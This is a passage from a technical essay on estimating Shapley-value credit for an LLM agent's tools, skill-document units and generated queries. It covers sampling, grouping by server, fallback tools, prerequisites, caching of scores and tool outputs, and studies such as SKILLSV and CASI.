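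Next come subsets of intermediate size. Two subsets are neighbours if they differ by one step. If {a} and {b} are already stored, for example, running {a, b} gives two marginal contributions at once: what b adds to a, and what a adds to b. For each untested subset C, the method adds up a priority for every stored neighbour:

$$A(C)=\sum_{\text{stored neighbours}}\frac{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{i,k}+\epsilon}}{\sqrt{m_{i,k}+1}}\times b$$

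Here i is the step by which the two subsets differ, k is the number of other steps present, m is the number of contributions of this kind collected so far, σ̂² is their variance, and ε is a small constant. The first factor is large when these contributions vary a lot or when there are few of them. The second factor, b, is larger for neighbours with lower scores, ranging from 1 for a neighbour that completed all three tasks to 4 for one that failed them all.

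The method first uses up to 40% of the budget to spread runs across steps and sizes. It then repeatedly runs the subset with the highest A(C). Finally, it combines the contributions as in stratified sampling.

The estimates are biased because the method favours subsets next to low-scoring ones, whereas stratified sampling requires a random selection within each size. If a step helps only when the agent would otherwise fail, the sample contains too many such cases and the step's value comes out too high. When the method has no contributions for a step at some size, it uses the average of the other steps at that size, which makes the steps look more alike than they are. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the estimates mainly for ranking steps. The bias disappears once the method has run all the subsets.

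In a ten-step skill, 99 subsets chosen in the initial stage gave 206 marginal contributions. The same number of subsets from random orders gave 130, of which 115 were distinct. The researchers tested accuracy on three skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps, which were small enough for them to score every subset. For a skill with n steps, the budget was 3n² subsets, or 243, 300 and 363. Their method had a lower error at small budgets than ordinary random orders, paired orders, a more evenly spread set of orders, and a version of the formula limited to small subsets.

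This is good evidence that reusing neighbours helps, but it covers only three skills, and the budgets are 18% to 47% of all subsets. With twenty steps, 3n² would be 1,200 subsets, or about 0.1% of the total, and no one has tested the method at that scale. The method is also slow, because the second stage chooses one subset at a time. For the ten-step skill, at least 180 of the 300 subsets would have to run one after another, which would take about a day at eight minutes each.

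Liu and colleagues also checked whether exact Shapley values identify important steps. Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values first lowered success faster than removing steps in leave-one-out or single-step order. But they measured success as an average over all subsets of the remaining steps. By that measure, the drop after the first removal is exactly half the removed step's Banzhaf value, so the test favours scores that average over subsets. A developer who wants to shorten a complete skill would care more about how well it works with only those steps missing.

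The comparison of estimates doesn't include KernelSHAP or any of its successors. This gap is important because Liu and colleagues report that the steps' effects were largely additive, which is when regression needs the fewest runs. Leverage SHAP with paired subsets might match or beat their method without the one-at-a-time runs.

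## Grouping tools and using their dependencies

Sampling reduces the number of subsets a developer has to run. A developer can also save runs by reducing the number of players, either by treating several tools as one player or by leaving some tools out of the calculation. Another option is to skip subsets in which a tool lacks something it needs. Grouping tools, leaving them out and skipping subsets can each change the resulting values.

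### One player per server

Suppose an agent has 40 tools from eight MCP servers with five tools each. Exact Shapley values for the 40 tools would take about 1.1 trillion runs. If each server is instead treated as a single player, whose tools are either all on the menu or all absent, there are 2^8 = 256 subsets. Running each one once costs $25.60 at $0.10 per run.

With so few subsets, random noise affects the Shapley values more. With one pass/fail run per subset, the standard error of a server's value can be as high as 0.14. Reducing that to 0.05 takes eight runs per subset, or 2,048 runs in total, at a cost of $205.

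One value per server may be enough for a developer who is deciding which servers to connect. But a server with one very useful tool and four distracting ones can have a value near zero, and that value doesn't show which tool to keep.

### Dividing a server's credit among its tools

Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value in 1977 to give credit to groups and to their members. *Agents that Matter* applies this Owen value to groups of LLM agents. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the calculation as a two-step process. For tools grouped by server, the first step calculates a Shapley value for each server as if it were one player, and the second divides that value among the server's tools. A tool's share depends on what it can achieve with the other servers when some of its own server's tools are missing.

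The Owen value is also an average over orders, like the Shapley value, but only over orders that keep each server's tools together. For a tool i on server G with g tools, in a menu with m servers, it is

$$\text{Ow}_i=\sum_{R}\ \sum_{T\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\left[v(U_R\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(U_R\cup T)\right]$$

where R runs over all selections of the other servers and U_R contains all the tools on the servers in R.

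Every subset in this formula splits at most one server. In the example, 256 subsets split none. For the rest, there are eight servers to split, 30 ways to include some but not all of its five tools, and 128 selections of the other seven servers:

$$256 + 8\times 30\times 128 = 30{,}976$$

These runs would cost about $3,100. The number of runs depends on how the tools are grouped. Five groups of eight would take 20,352 runs, and ten groups of four would take 72,704. With random orders instead of enumeration, keeping each server's tools together doesn't reduce the number of runs per order, because adding 40 tools one at a time still takes 39 new runs.

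The saving comes from leaving out every menu that includes some but not all of the tools from each of two or more servers. If tools interact only in pairs, the Owen and Shapley values are the same, because two tools split their joint effect equally whether or not they share a server. The values can differ when three or more tools from more than one server work together. If a task needs two tools from one server and one from another, the Shapley value gives each tool a third of the credit. The Owen value gives half to each server, so the two tools that share a server get a quarter each.

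The earlier agent with web search (W), an encyclopedia (K) and a calculator (C) has an interaction of this kind:

| Grouping | W | K | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| W and K on one server, C on another | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.250 |
| W and C on one server, K on another | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.375 |

The agent and its scores are the same in all three rows. In the last row, web search gets almost twice as much credit as the encyclopedia, although the two tools are interchangeable. Owen values can therefore mislead a developer who compares tools on different servers, but they still give equal credit to equivalent tools on the same server.

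### Leaving out unused tools

A tool that never changes any score can be left out without affecting the other tools' values. A tool the agent didn't call when it had the full menu may not meet this condition, because the agent might call it when other tools are missing. If every uncalled tool could be left out, a task that used only four of the 40 tools would require scoring just 16 subsets.

But an unused tool may be a fallback. If the agent always prefers web search to the encyclopedia when it has both, the log of the full-menu run contains no encyclopedia calls. If the developer then leaves the encyclopedia out of every run, web search gets a value of 0.55 instead of 0.233, and the calculator gets 0.25. If the developer instead keeps the encyclopedia on the menu in every run without making it a player, web search gets zero, because the encyclopedia always replaces it when it is missing.

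Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, worked out when this kind of reduction is safe. Their players are the examples used to train a model, and the score is how well the model handles one test case. For each test case they choose a support set A, the training examples that influence the prediction of a model trained on all the data. Leaving out the other examples is lossless if

$$v(S)=v(S\cap A)\quad\text{for every subset } S$$

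which they call exact locality. Everything outside A is then a null player, and the number of subsets falls from 2^n to 2^|A|.

Some nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case by a vote among similar training examples, meet this condition. Locality is exact if every example within a fixed distance votes, because removing one doesn't change which others vote. If only the five nearest vote, removing one brings in the sixth. An agent with substitute tools resembles the five-nearest version, since removing one tool can lead it to use another, so the tools it used with the full menu don't form a safe support set.

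When locality is only approximate, Yang and colleagues limit the error for a player i in A:

$$\left|\phi_i-\phi_i^{\text{local}}\right|\le\frac12\sum_{u\notin A}\ell_i(u)$$

Here ℓ_i(u) is the most that adding the omitted player u can change i's marginal contribution. The limit on the error is half of ℓ_i(u) because u comes before i in half of all orders. In the three-tool example, adding the encyclopedia can lower web search's contribution from 0.80 to zero, so the limit is 0.40, and the actual error is 0.317. The limit is useful only if ℓ_i(u) is small, and a developer can't check that without running some subsets that contain the omitted tool.

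Looking for fallbacks directly takes less compute. The developer removes each used tool in turn, reruns the agent, and adds any newly called tool to the support set. Repeating this with the enlarged set finds the encyclopedia after one round. This check can still miss a tool that the agent calls only when several others are absent.

Because Shapley values are additive, support sets can differ by task. If 100 tasks each had a safe support set of four tools, exact values for all of them would take 1,600 runs, or $160. Yang and colleagues save even more by training a model on each subset once and testing it on many cases. This doesn't work for agents, which need a new run for every task.

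### Tools that matter without being called

Exact locality also requires that unused tools have no effect by being on the menu. The experiment by Paturi and colleagues is a counterexample, since a useless tool made correct answers much rarer. Larger menus give more evidence that this requirement fails.

*ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested seven models on simulated calendar, email and file tasks with 25, 100 or 250 tools. With every tool visible, the agents completed 32.1% of tasks. A filter that showed only the tools needed for the next step raised this to 85.7%. However, the filter showed an average of one tool per step, so it made most of the decisions for the model. It also relied on exact descriptions of what each tool requires and produces, which real tools often lack. Trimming an ordinary menu may help much less, or do harm. When the menu contained only the five or ten tools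 whose descriptions best matched the request, agents completed only about 22% of tasks, fewer than with every tool visible.

The order of tools in the menu can also affect an agent's success. Yan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *The Menu Is an Execution Prior*, gave an agent a menu of 32 tools for each of 304 tasks from ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of web services. Reordering the same 32 tools raised success from 73.7% to 77.3%, about 11 more tasks. A score v(S) should depend only on which tools are in S, so a developer has to keep the tools' relative order fixed or shuffle it in every run and average the results.

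Order has a larger effect on which tool a model calls. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services. Each group had 100 requests that any of its tools could handle. The researchers ran every request five times, moving a different tool to the top of the menu each time. They measured bias as the distance between the tools' shares of the calls, P_i, and equal shares:

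$$\delta=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i-\frac15\right|$$

Bias towards particular tools ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which means that 37% of Claude's calls would have to go to other tools to make the shares equal. The same measure for menu positions ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek. Current models may be less biased, since these models are all from 2025 or earlier and the larger Qwen models in the study were less biased than the smaller ones.

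Tool descriptions accounted for much of the preference. Replacing the description of each group's most popular tool with random text moved an average of 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's calls to different tools. Blankenstein and colleagues also reduced a group of five sentiment-analysis tools to four, three or two. Bias rose or fell depending on which tools remained. Removing one tool can therefore change how a model divides its calls between two others.

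If the tools work equally well, these preferences don't affect task success, and interchangeable tools have equal Shapley values even if the model rarely calls some of them. Preferences matter when the tools differ in quality. Suppose an agent gets 10% of questions right with no tools, 90% with a good search tool and 60% with a poor one. If it picks the poor tool 80% of the time when it has both, it gets 66% right. Adding the poor tool raises accuracy by 0.50 when the menu is empty and lowers it by 0.24 when the good tool is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.13. A developer who kept the poor tool because its value is positive would get 24 percentage points less accuracy than with the good tool alone.

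Blankenstein and colleagues reduced bias by having a small model list the tools that could handle a request and then choosing one at random. The model's lists contained almost no unsuitable tools but missed about 11% of the suitable ones. A developer could use such a list to find fallbacks before leaving tools out of a Shapley calculation.

### Prerequisites

Some tools can't work without others. Yan and colleagues give the example of emailing a customer a receipt. The agent looks up the order, creates the receipt, finds the customer's email address, and sends the message. If a subset includes the sending tool but not the address tool, the agent has no address to send the receipt to. Running the agent with that subset tests what happens when the workflow breaks rather than how good the sending tool is.

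These four tools have 16 subsets. If the receipt and address tools both need the lookup first, and sending needs both of them, only six subsets contain every tool's prerequisites: the empty menu, the lookup alone, the lookup with either or both of the receipt and address tools, and all four tools. Only two of the 24 possible orders add every tool after its prerequisites.

One option is to average contributions over only those two orders. This avoids broken workflows but changes the credit drastically. If the score is 1 for sending the receipt and 0 otherwise, the ordinary Shapley value gives each of the four tools 0.25. But in both feasible orders the sending tool comes last and produces the whole gain, so it gets 1 and the other three get 0. A developer who deleted the order lookup because its value was 0 would leave the agent unable to send the receipt.

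The developer can instead keep the ordinary Shapley value and save the same runs by running only the six workable subsets and assuming that a tool without its prerequisites adds nothing. For example, a menu with the lookup and sending tools gets the score of the lookup alone. With 20 tools in five separate workflows like this one, the number of runs falls from 1,048,576 to 7,776, and the cost from $105,000 to $778.

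The assumption can be wrong, since the customer's address might already be in the request or the agent might get it another way. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that agents often manage without a supposed prerequisite. The benchmark's standard 32-tool menus contained every tool in the reference solution for only 51% of tasks, yet the agent succeeded on 73.7%, so at least 69 of the 304 tasks succeeded without the full set. Lenient grading may explain some of these successes. On a separate set of 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 as the grader accepted 34% of the answers from Yan and colleagues' method, while GPT-3.5 accepted 70%.

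Prerequisites are also hard to identify automatically. One method is to check whether one tool's outputs match another's required inputs. In Yan and colleagues' test, predictions of which tools depend on each other were 67.6% accurate with input and output information and 62.8% accurate from tool names alone. A developer would need to check the predicted links before using them to skip runs.

### SKILLSV

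The method that Li and colleagues developed for valuing parts of skill documents, SKILLSV, uses both grouping and prerequisites. Its players are units of text or files, not tools. A skill makes a stronger case for excluding subsets, because deleting a script that the remaining text tells the agent to run leaves a faulty document. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the skill into units, usually one for each item in a list and one for each attached file.
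2. Use nine fixed rules to find dependencies, such as a link to another section or a variable that another unit defines.
3. Draw an order in which every unit follows the units it needs. Units from the same section stay together where the dependencies allow, as tools from the same server do in the Owen value.
4. Draw eight tasks and run the agent on them with no skill, with only the skill's opening description, and with the full skill.
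5. Add the units in order, running the agent on the same eight tasks after each addition. Stop once the score is within 0.05 of the full skill's score, and give the remaining units zero for this order.
6. Repeat with new orders and tasks, and average each unit's contributions.

The values depend on how the method draws orders. If unit x must come before y and z can come anywhere, the feasible orders are xyz, xzy and zxy. The sampler chooses at random among the units that could come next, so it starts with z half the time. This gives zxy a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. A sampler that made all three equally likely would give different values, so Li and colleagues treat the choice of sampler as part of the definition.

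Using the same tasks throughout an order greatly reduces random error. With the smallest task sets tested, the difference between two scores had about one sixth as much variance when both scores came from the same tasks as when they came from different ones.

To separate the effect of a unit's content from that of its length, the researchers remove units in two ways, described below. Without shortcuts, K orders of n units on M tasks would take

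$$2\times K\times(n+1)\times M$$

runs, which gives the earlier figure of 40,800 for ten orders, 50 units and 40 tasks. SKILLSV takes

$$K\,b\,[4+2\gamma(n-2)]$$

runs, where b is the number of tasks per order and γ is the share of intermediate steps that it runs before stopping. With b = 8 and the γ of about 0.2 that Li and colleagues measured, the total falls to 1,856, or $186 at $0.10 per run.

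Early stopping can hide real effects. With eight pass/fail tasks, scores change in steps of 0.125, so a score is within 0.05 of the full skill's score only when the number of successes is the same. This can happen by chance after only a few units. If one of the remaining units would have added a success and another would have removed one, both get zero credit.

On artificial skills with known answers, SKILLSV correctly identified redundant units, units that work only together, a harmful unit and a useless one. When units were deleted from four real skills in order of increasing value, SKILLSV preserved the agent's score on new tasks better than leave-one-out, a GPT-5.5 judge or random deletion. Its area under the curve, which summarises performance over the whole sequence of deletions, was 0.026 higher than leave-one-out's and 0.082 higher than random deletion's.

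Li and colleagues also gave an editor the SKILLSV values and had it shorten each skill. The shortened skills had 69% as many tokens on average and scored 1.3 points lower. They call the shortening lossless, but the tests were too small to establish that. For the mathematics skill, the score fell by 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14.5 to a rise of 4.8. The comparison also doesn't show how much an editor could have cut without seeing the values.

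In one skill, for household tasks in a simulated home, the top 10% of units received all the credit. This may reflect the small sample more than the skill. The units' values added up to 0.052, a net gain of five successes out of 96 over 12 orders of eight tasks. With only five net successes to divide among 48 units, most would have received zero even if they had small effects.

### Separating a tool's content from its length

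Deleting a unit from a skill removes information but also shortens the prompt, which may itself help the agent. SKILLSV also calculates values with padding, which replaces each missing unit with neutral text of the same length. The padded value measures what the unit's content contributes. Subtracting the deletion value from it shows how much the unit's length lowers performance. If a unit has a padded value of 0.04 and a deletion value of 0.01, its content is useful but its length lowers performance by 0.03, so a developer should shorten it rather than delete it.

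Li and colleagues used both kinds of removal only on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about business documents. The effects of length there were measurable but varied much less than the deletion values. This calculation assumes that the padding affects the agent only through its length.

A developer could apply the same idea to tool definitions. The neutral text would have to go outside the list of tools, because a dummy tool is something the agent might call. Padding would also remove any effect of what the definition says. To measure that separately, the developer can add a version that leaves the definition visible but forbids calls to the tool. For any given menu, this gives four scores:

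| Version of the tool | Score | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Available | v₁ | |
| Visible, but calls forbidden | v₂ | v₁ − v₂: the benefit of being able to call it |
| Replaced by neutral text | v₃ | v₂ − v₃: the effect of what its definition says |
| Deleted | v₄ | v₃ − v₄: the effect of its length |

The three differences add up to v₁ − v₄, the tool's ordinary marginal contribution. A tool with a large benefit and a harmful definition needs a better description, while one with almost no benefit can be removed.

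## Caching tool outputs and subset scores

Caching can also save money by letting software look up an earlier result instead of repeating the work. A score cache stores v(S) for every subset S the developer has already tested, so reusing a score saves a whole run. A tool-output cache stores the results of individual tool calls, and each reuse saves one call within a run.

### Storing subset scores

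*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that with a score cache, the total time is roughly the number of distinct subsets multiplied by the time to score one. The cache therefore helps only if the same subset comes up more than once. This happens with random orders, because different orders can start with the same tools. For example, the orders W, K, C and K, W, C both pass through {W, K}. Subsets never repeat in exact enumeration or in methods that sample subsets without replacement.

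*CaSh* (Tang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often subset scores repeat when the players are, for example, sets of data whose owners want a fair price. Nearly 15% of the scores in its experiments with random orders were repeats. Adding a cache to several sampling methods cut total computing time by 8% to 29%. Most repeats were of very small or very large subsets, so the cache stores only those, which saves memory. A developer testing agents can store every score, because a few thousand scores take up almost no space and a lookup takes almost no time compared with a run.

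Subsets of intermediate size rarely repeat because there are so many of them. A random order passes through a given subset of s tools only if those s tools all come first, which has a probability of one divided by the number of subsets of that size. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses this to calculate the chance that a subset is still missing from the cache after m orders:

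$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}\right)^{m}$$

With twenty tools and 100 random orders, the chance that a given subset never appears is 0.6% for a single tool, 59% for a pair and 99.95% for a subset of ten. Adding up the expected number of distinct subsets of each size shows how much scoring a cache avoids for the whole menu. The table is based on 100 random orders and counts the empty and full menus once each, even without a cache.

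| Tools | Runs without a cache | Runs with a cache | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 902 | 481 | 47% |
| 20 | 1,902 | 1,686 | 11% |
| 40 | 3,902 | 3,762 | 4% |

So the cache saves least on large menus, where the developer most needs to save. The do-Shapley paper reports the same pattern for 100 players (variables in a causal model). With 1,000 orders, a cache cut the time from 26 minutes 1 second to 25 minutes 20 seconds.

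The same paper increases cache reuse by letting several subsets share an entry. If the causal model implies that a variable can't affect the result once certain others are present, the software drops that variable before looking up the subset. This reduced the time to 21 minutes and 14 seconds. For tools, the closest equivalent is the earlier shortcut of ignoring any tool whose prerequisites are missing.

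Tang and colleagues say that their cache adds no error to the estimates, which is true only if a subset gets the same score every time, and agent runs vary. Suppose the developer scores each subset with a single pass/fail run and stores the result. Every order starts with the empty menu and ends with the full one, so the Shapley values will add up to exactly 1, 0 or −1, whatever the tools' real gain is. Fresh runs for each of 100 orders would average out most of this error. A developer who uses a cache should run the empty and full menus many times and store the averages. The single-tool and leave-one-out subsets are also worth extra runs, since each one's score has more weight than a mid-sized subset's.

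A score cache is most useful when the menu changes. Suppose a developer has scored all 1,024 subsets of ten tools and then adds an eleventh. Half of the 2,048 subsets of the new menu lack the new tool, so their scores are already in the cache, and the update costs $102 instead of $205 at $0.10 per run. Removing a tool requires no new runs. The cached scores are valid only if everything else stays the same, including the model, the tasks, the tool definitions and the order of the menu. If the provider updates the model, the developer has to score every subset again.

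### Storing tool outputs

Runs with different subsets often include some of the same tool calls. For example, a coding agent may start by running the project's tests whether or not it has web search. To reuse the output safely, the software has to check that the tool, the arguments (the inputs the model wrote for the call), and the state of the environment all match the earlier call.

The state matters because the same call can return different results at different times. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again. A cache that checked only the tool and its arguments would return the old text on the second read, and the agent might conclude that its edit had failed.

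Their cache avoids this by comparing the whole sequence of calls since the start of the run. Suppose that in one run an agent runs the tests, reads `prices.py` and edits it. In a later run, with a different menu, the lookups might go as follows:

1. The agent runs the tests. An earlier run started from the same clean environment with the same call, so this is a hit. The software returns the stored test report without running the tests.
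2. The agent reads `config.py`. No earlier run did this straight after the tests, so this is a miss, and the software has to make the call.
3. To do that, it needs an environment in which the tests have already run. If it saved a copy at that point, it continues from the copy. Otherwise, it starts a new environment and repeats the calls so far.
4. It adds the new output to the cache, where later runs can find it.

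Saving a copy of the environment takes time too, so the software does it only after calls that would take longer to repeat. Developers can also mark calls that don't change anything, such as file reads. The software then ignores those calls when it compares sequences, which produces more cache hits.

Kumar and colleagues built the cache for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same task many times. Its hit rate averaged 14% to 25% for command-line tasks, 33% for database queries and 64% for questions about videos. Waiting for tools had taken up 7% to 43% of each run on average, depending on the type of task, so even a perfect cache couldn't have saved more time than that.

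Caching would make the average database query about 1.4 times as fast, not 2.9 times, which is the paper's estimate. A hit took 6.5 milliseconds instead of 56.6, which is 8.7 times as fast, and the estimate comes from multiplying 8.7 by the hit rate. But two thirds of the calls would still take 56.6 milliseconds, so the average would fall only to about 40. On the harder command-line tasks, the median time per call fell from 18.7 seconds to 2.7 for the smaller model, although only 14% of calls were hits. Most of that gain probably came from having copies of the environment ready in advance.

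### Why hits are rare

Agents word their calls differently from run to run, even with an identical menu. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments. The models varied their search queries, date formats and message wording. This variation was not significantly related to whether the agent succeeded, but a cache that requires an exact match will miss if even one argument differs.

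Differences also tend to appear early, with 60% of the first ones in Yagubyan's runs coming within the first two steps. If the tools can change the environment, one early difference can prevent every later cache hit in that run, even if the remaining calls are the same.

Cache misses become more common when the menu changes. An agent that has the encyclopedia may look up a country's population there and use web search only to check the date of the census. Without the encyclopedia, it has to search the web for the population itself, and that query isn't in the cache. None of the caching studies here changed the menu between runs, so a Shapley experiment would probably have lower hit rates than theirs.

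A cache can also reuse a result when a new query means the same thing as an earlier one. *Cortex* (Ruan, Bi and colleagues, 2025) stores web search results and uses embeddings to find earlier queries similar to the new one. A small language model then judges whether the old result answers the new query. On question sets chosen to contain many similar questions, the hit rate was over 85%, compared with less than 20% for exact matches. Accuracy with the judge was about the same as without a cache, but it fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on one benchmark when the judge was removed.

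Loose matching has an extra risk in menu comparisons. Suppose the encyclopedia helps the agent write a more precise web query. If the cache matches this query to a vaguer one from a run without the encyclopedia, both runs get the same search results, and the scores don't reflect the benefit of having both tools.

### What a tool-output cache saves

A cache hit saves the tool's fee and the wait for its output, but the model still has to write the call, read the output and decide what to do next.

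The ten-turn run from the earlier cost example makes four web searches at one cent each. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 such runs, and half of the searches are hits. The cache then saves $20, whichever model the developer uses:

| Model | Without a cache | With half the searches cached | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $980 | $960 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $275 | $255 | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $52 | $32 | 39% |

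This assumes the developer's own software runs the searches. If the model provider runs them, the developer can't intercept the calls. Caching search results would save nothing on runs with subsets that lack web search.

Similarly, Ruan and colleagues' cache cut search fees from $6.50 to $0.64 but reduced the total cost by only 7%, because the processors running the model cost $76 either way. With the cache, however, the system handled more than five times as many requests per second, largely because the search service limits how many queries a customer can send per minute. A developer who wants to run hundreds of subsets at once may hit the same kind of limit, and a cache could then save much more time than money.

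The results of some calls should never come from a cache. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates requests for information from commands. The same messaging tool can read the latest message, which is safe to cache for a short time, or send a new one, which is not. If the software answered a repeated "send" from its cache, the agent would get a confirmation but no message would go out. In a test that replaces the real tool with a stand-in, the stand-in would have no record of the message, and a successful run could count as a failure. *ToolCaching* uses a language model to classify each call, with nearly 90% accuracy. That may be accurate enough to speed up a film recommendation service, but a developer with a few dozen tools would do better to label them by hand.

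Stored information also goes out of date. By default, Zhai and colleagues keep real-time data for one minute, computation results for five minutes and static knowledge for an hour. A Shapley experiment needs to keep every output until it ends, so that all the subsets get the same information. Otherwise, if half of the subsets ran on Monday and half on Tuesday, changes in the news or in share prices could look like effects of the tools. The developer can delete the cache afterwards. However, keeping every output also hides unreliability. If a search service fails one time in ten, the cache stores either a failure or a success and repeats it in every later run that makes the same call.

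### CASI: one set of outputs, 31 subsets

Caching tool outputs offers limited savings because the model makes different calls when given different menus. CASI, a method by Cheng and colleagues, avoids this problem by having the model act only once. The software then scores every subset from the stored outputs.

Cheng and colleagues work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, on the advertisements that appear with search results. When a user searches for something, a language model writes five queries, and each retrieves a list of candidate ads. An auction then chooses which ads win from the combined list. The company sees how much the winning ads are worth but not which queries deserve the credit. The players are the five queries, not tools, and CASI values them as follows:

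1. The model writes the five queries once.
2. Each query retrieves its candidate ads once, and the software stores the five lists.
3. For each of the 31 non-empty subsets of queries, the software merges the stored lists and calculates a score. The empty subset gets zero.
4. The Shapley formula turns the scores into one value per query.

No subset requires new writing or retrieval, so scoring is the only work that doubles with each added query. The researchers score the subsets in two ways. Rerunning the auction for each merged list is more realistic but too slow for training. During training they use a faster evaluator, which ranks the full list of ads once and then filters that ranking for each subset.

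To check the cheaper evaluator, they reran the auction for all 31 subsets for each of 1,200 requests. They ran each subset three times, or seven times for 50 of the requests, and used the median result. This took 117,800 auctions. The cheaper evaluator had scores for 1,171 of these requests.

In 64.4% of query pairs, the two queries together were worth less than the sum of their separate values, and they were worth more in only 7.4%. This is expected when ads compete for limited space. If there is one space, and one query finds an ad worth 10 while the other finds an ad worth 9, the pair is worth 10, not 19. Adding a query can even lower the value of a set, because the auction may rank a less valuable ad higher. The full set of queries was worth nothing for 330 requests, but for 103 of those, some smaller set was worth something.

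The cheaper evaluator was poor at judging individual contributions. When adding a query changed the auction result, the evaluator matched the auction on whether the change was good or bad in 59.25% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the query joined three or four others, the match rate was only 53% to 54%. The auction results were also noisy, since two halves of the repeated auctions matched on the direction of a change only about 77% of the time. But extra repeats didn't bring the evaluator closer to the auction, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the evaluator.

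Averaging over subsets helped somewhat. Cheng and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values from the auction results and compared them with credit based on the evaluators' scores. The table gives the median cosine similarity, after subtracting each request's average credit:

| Credit rule | Filtering one stored ranking | Ranking again for each subset |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley (CASI) | 0.424 | 0.601 |
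| Single query | 0.388 | 0.603 |
| Banzhaf | 0.380 | 0.598 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.227 | 0.280 |

With the training evaluator, Shapley credit was slightly better than single-query credit, by 0.036 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.068), though this comparison favours CASI because the target is also a Shapley value. The advantage disappeared with an evaluator that ranks the ads again for each subset. The choice of evaluator made far more difference than the choice between Shapley and single-query credit. The software can safely reuse the list of ads that a query retrieves, because that list is the same in every subset. Reusing the ranking is risky because it may depend on which other ads are in the list.

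Leave-one-out did badly with both evaluators. It depends only on what a query adds to the other four, which is where the training evaluator agreed least with the auction.

### Training and production results

Cheng and colleagues then used the credit to train the model that writes the queries. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all five queries get the same reward. CASI adds a bonus for queries with above-average Shapley values and subtracts the same total from the rest. The researchers trained five models with each method and measured the average auction value of their queries on 1,000 new requests.

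| Training method | Average auction value |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.3 |
| Same reward for every query | 43.3 |
| Single-query credit | 55.0 |
| Shapley credit (CASI) | 66.7 |

Only CASI improved on the starting model. It beat single-query credit by 11.7 points (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 17.1). This gap is surprisingly large given how similar the two kinds of credit were in the earlier comparison, and the paper doesn't explain it. The paper also doesn't report results for training with the more accurate evaluator. Single-query credit did just as well with that evaluator, and it needs 6 scores instead of 31.

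In a seven-day test on 10% of the company's search traffic, the model trained with CASI increased value to advertisers by 3.51% and spending on search ads by 5.08% compared with the existing production system. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Shapley credit.

### Crediting outputs and crediting availability

CASI measures how much each query's results contributed to the outcome, not how the model would have written the other queries if it could have written only four. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters more for tools. A developer who deletes stored outputs learns which ones mattered in a completed run, but not how the agent would have behaved without a tool.

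Crediting tool outputs is much cheaper than rerunning the agent. Suppose a run on Sonnet 5.5 produced five tool outputs of 1,200 tokens each. For each of the 32 subsets of these outputs, the developer can give the model the 2,000-token prompt and the outputs in that subset, and ask only for a 300-token final answer. This costs about 1.3 cents per subset, or $0.42 in total. Running the agent 32 times would cost $8.80.

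But the values can be very different. Suppose the earlier agent has its full menu of web search (W), an encyclopedia (K) and a calculator (C). It searches the web for two populations, divides one by the other with the calculator, and never opens the encyclopedia. It answers correctly 10% of the time without any tool outputs and 40% of the time with only the search results. If the developer deletes the search results but keeps the calculator's result, the agent answers correctly 90% of the time, because it can still read the answer from the calculator's result.

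| What receives credit | W | K | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability of each tool | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| Stored outputs | 0.150 | 0 | 0.650 |
| Stored outputs, deleting C's whenever W's is missing | 0.550 | 0 | 0.250 |

The encyclopedia gets no credit because it produced no output, although it could have replaced web search. The calculator gets most of the credit in the second row because its result already reflects what the search tool found. Deleting the calculator's result along with the search results it depends on fixes this, as the third row shows, but the encyclopedia still gets zero. CASI doesn't have the calculator's problem because the model writes all five queries before it sees any results.

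A method that credits outputs would also give zero credit to a tool the model doesn't call, even if the tool's presence on the menu does harm, as in Paturi and colleagues' experiment. They kept the tool and added one sentence about its scope to the model's instructions. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 41 percentage points, to 64.4%, though some models then used their tools less when they needed them.

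The two kinds of credit sometimes agree. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, tested two agents on 25 software debugging tasks. The agents could look up error logs, developers' discussions and project plans. A judge model read each recorded run and assessed whether each lookup had made success more likely. For both agents, it rated most log lookups as useful and most lookups of discussions and plans as not useful.

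Iskandar and Gamez then removed the tools and ran the agents again. Without discussions and plans, one agent solved nine tasks instead of eight, and the other still solved nine. When they removed the logs as well, the agents solved six and five. These are small differences on a small set of tasks, and they didn't test discussions and plans separately. Still, the results changed in the direction the judge's verdicts implied, as one would expect when the useful tool has no good substitute on the menu. When tools can replace each other, a developer choosing a menu needs to credit tools for being available, which means paying for the reruns.

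## Reusing model computation between runs

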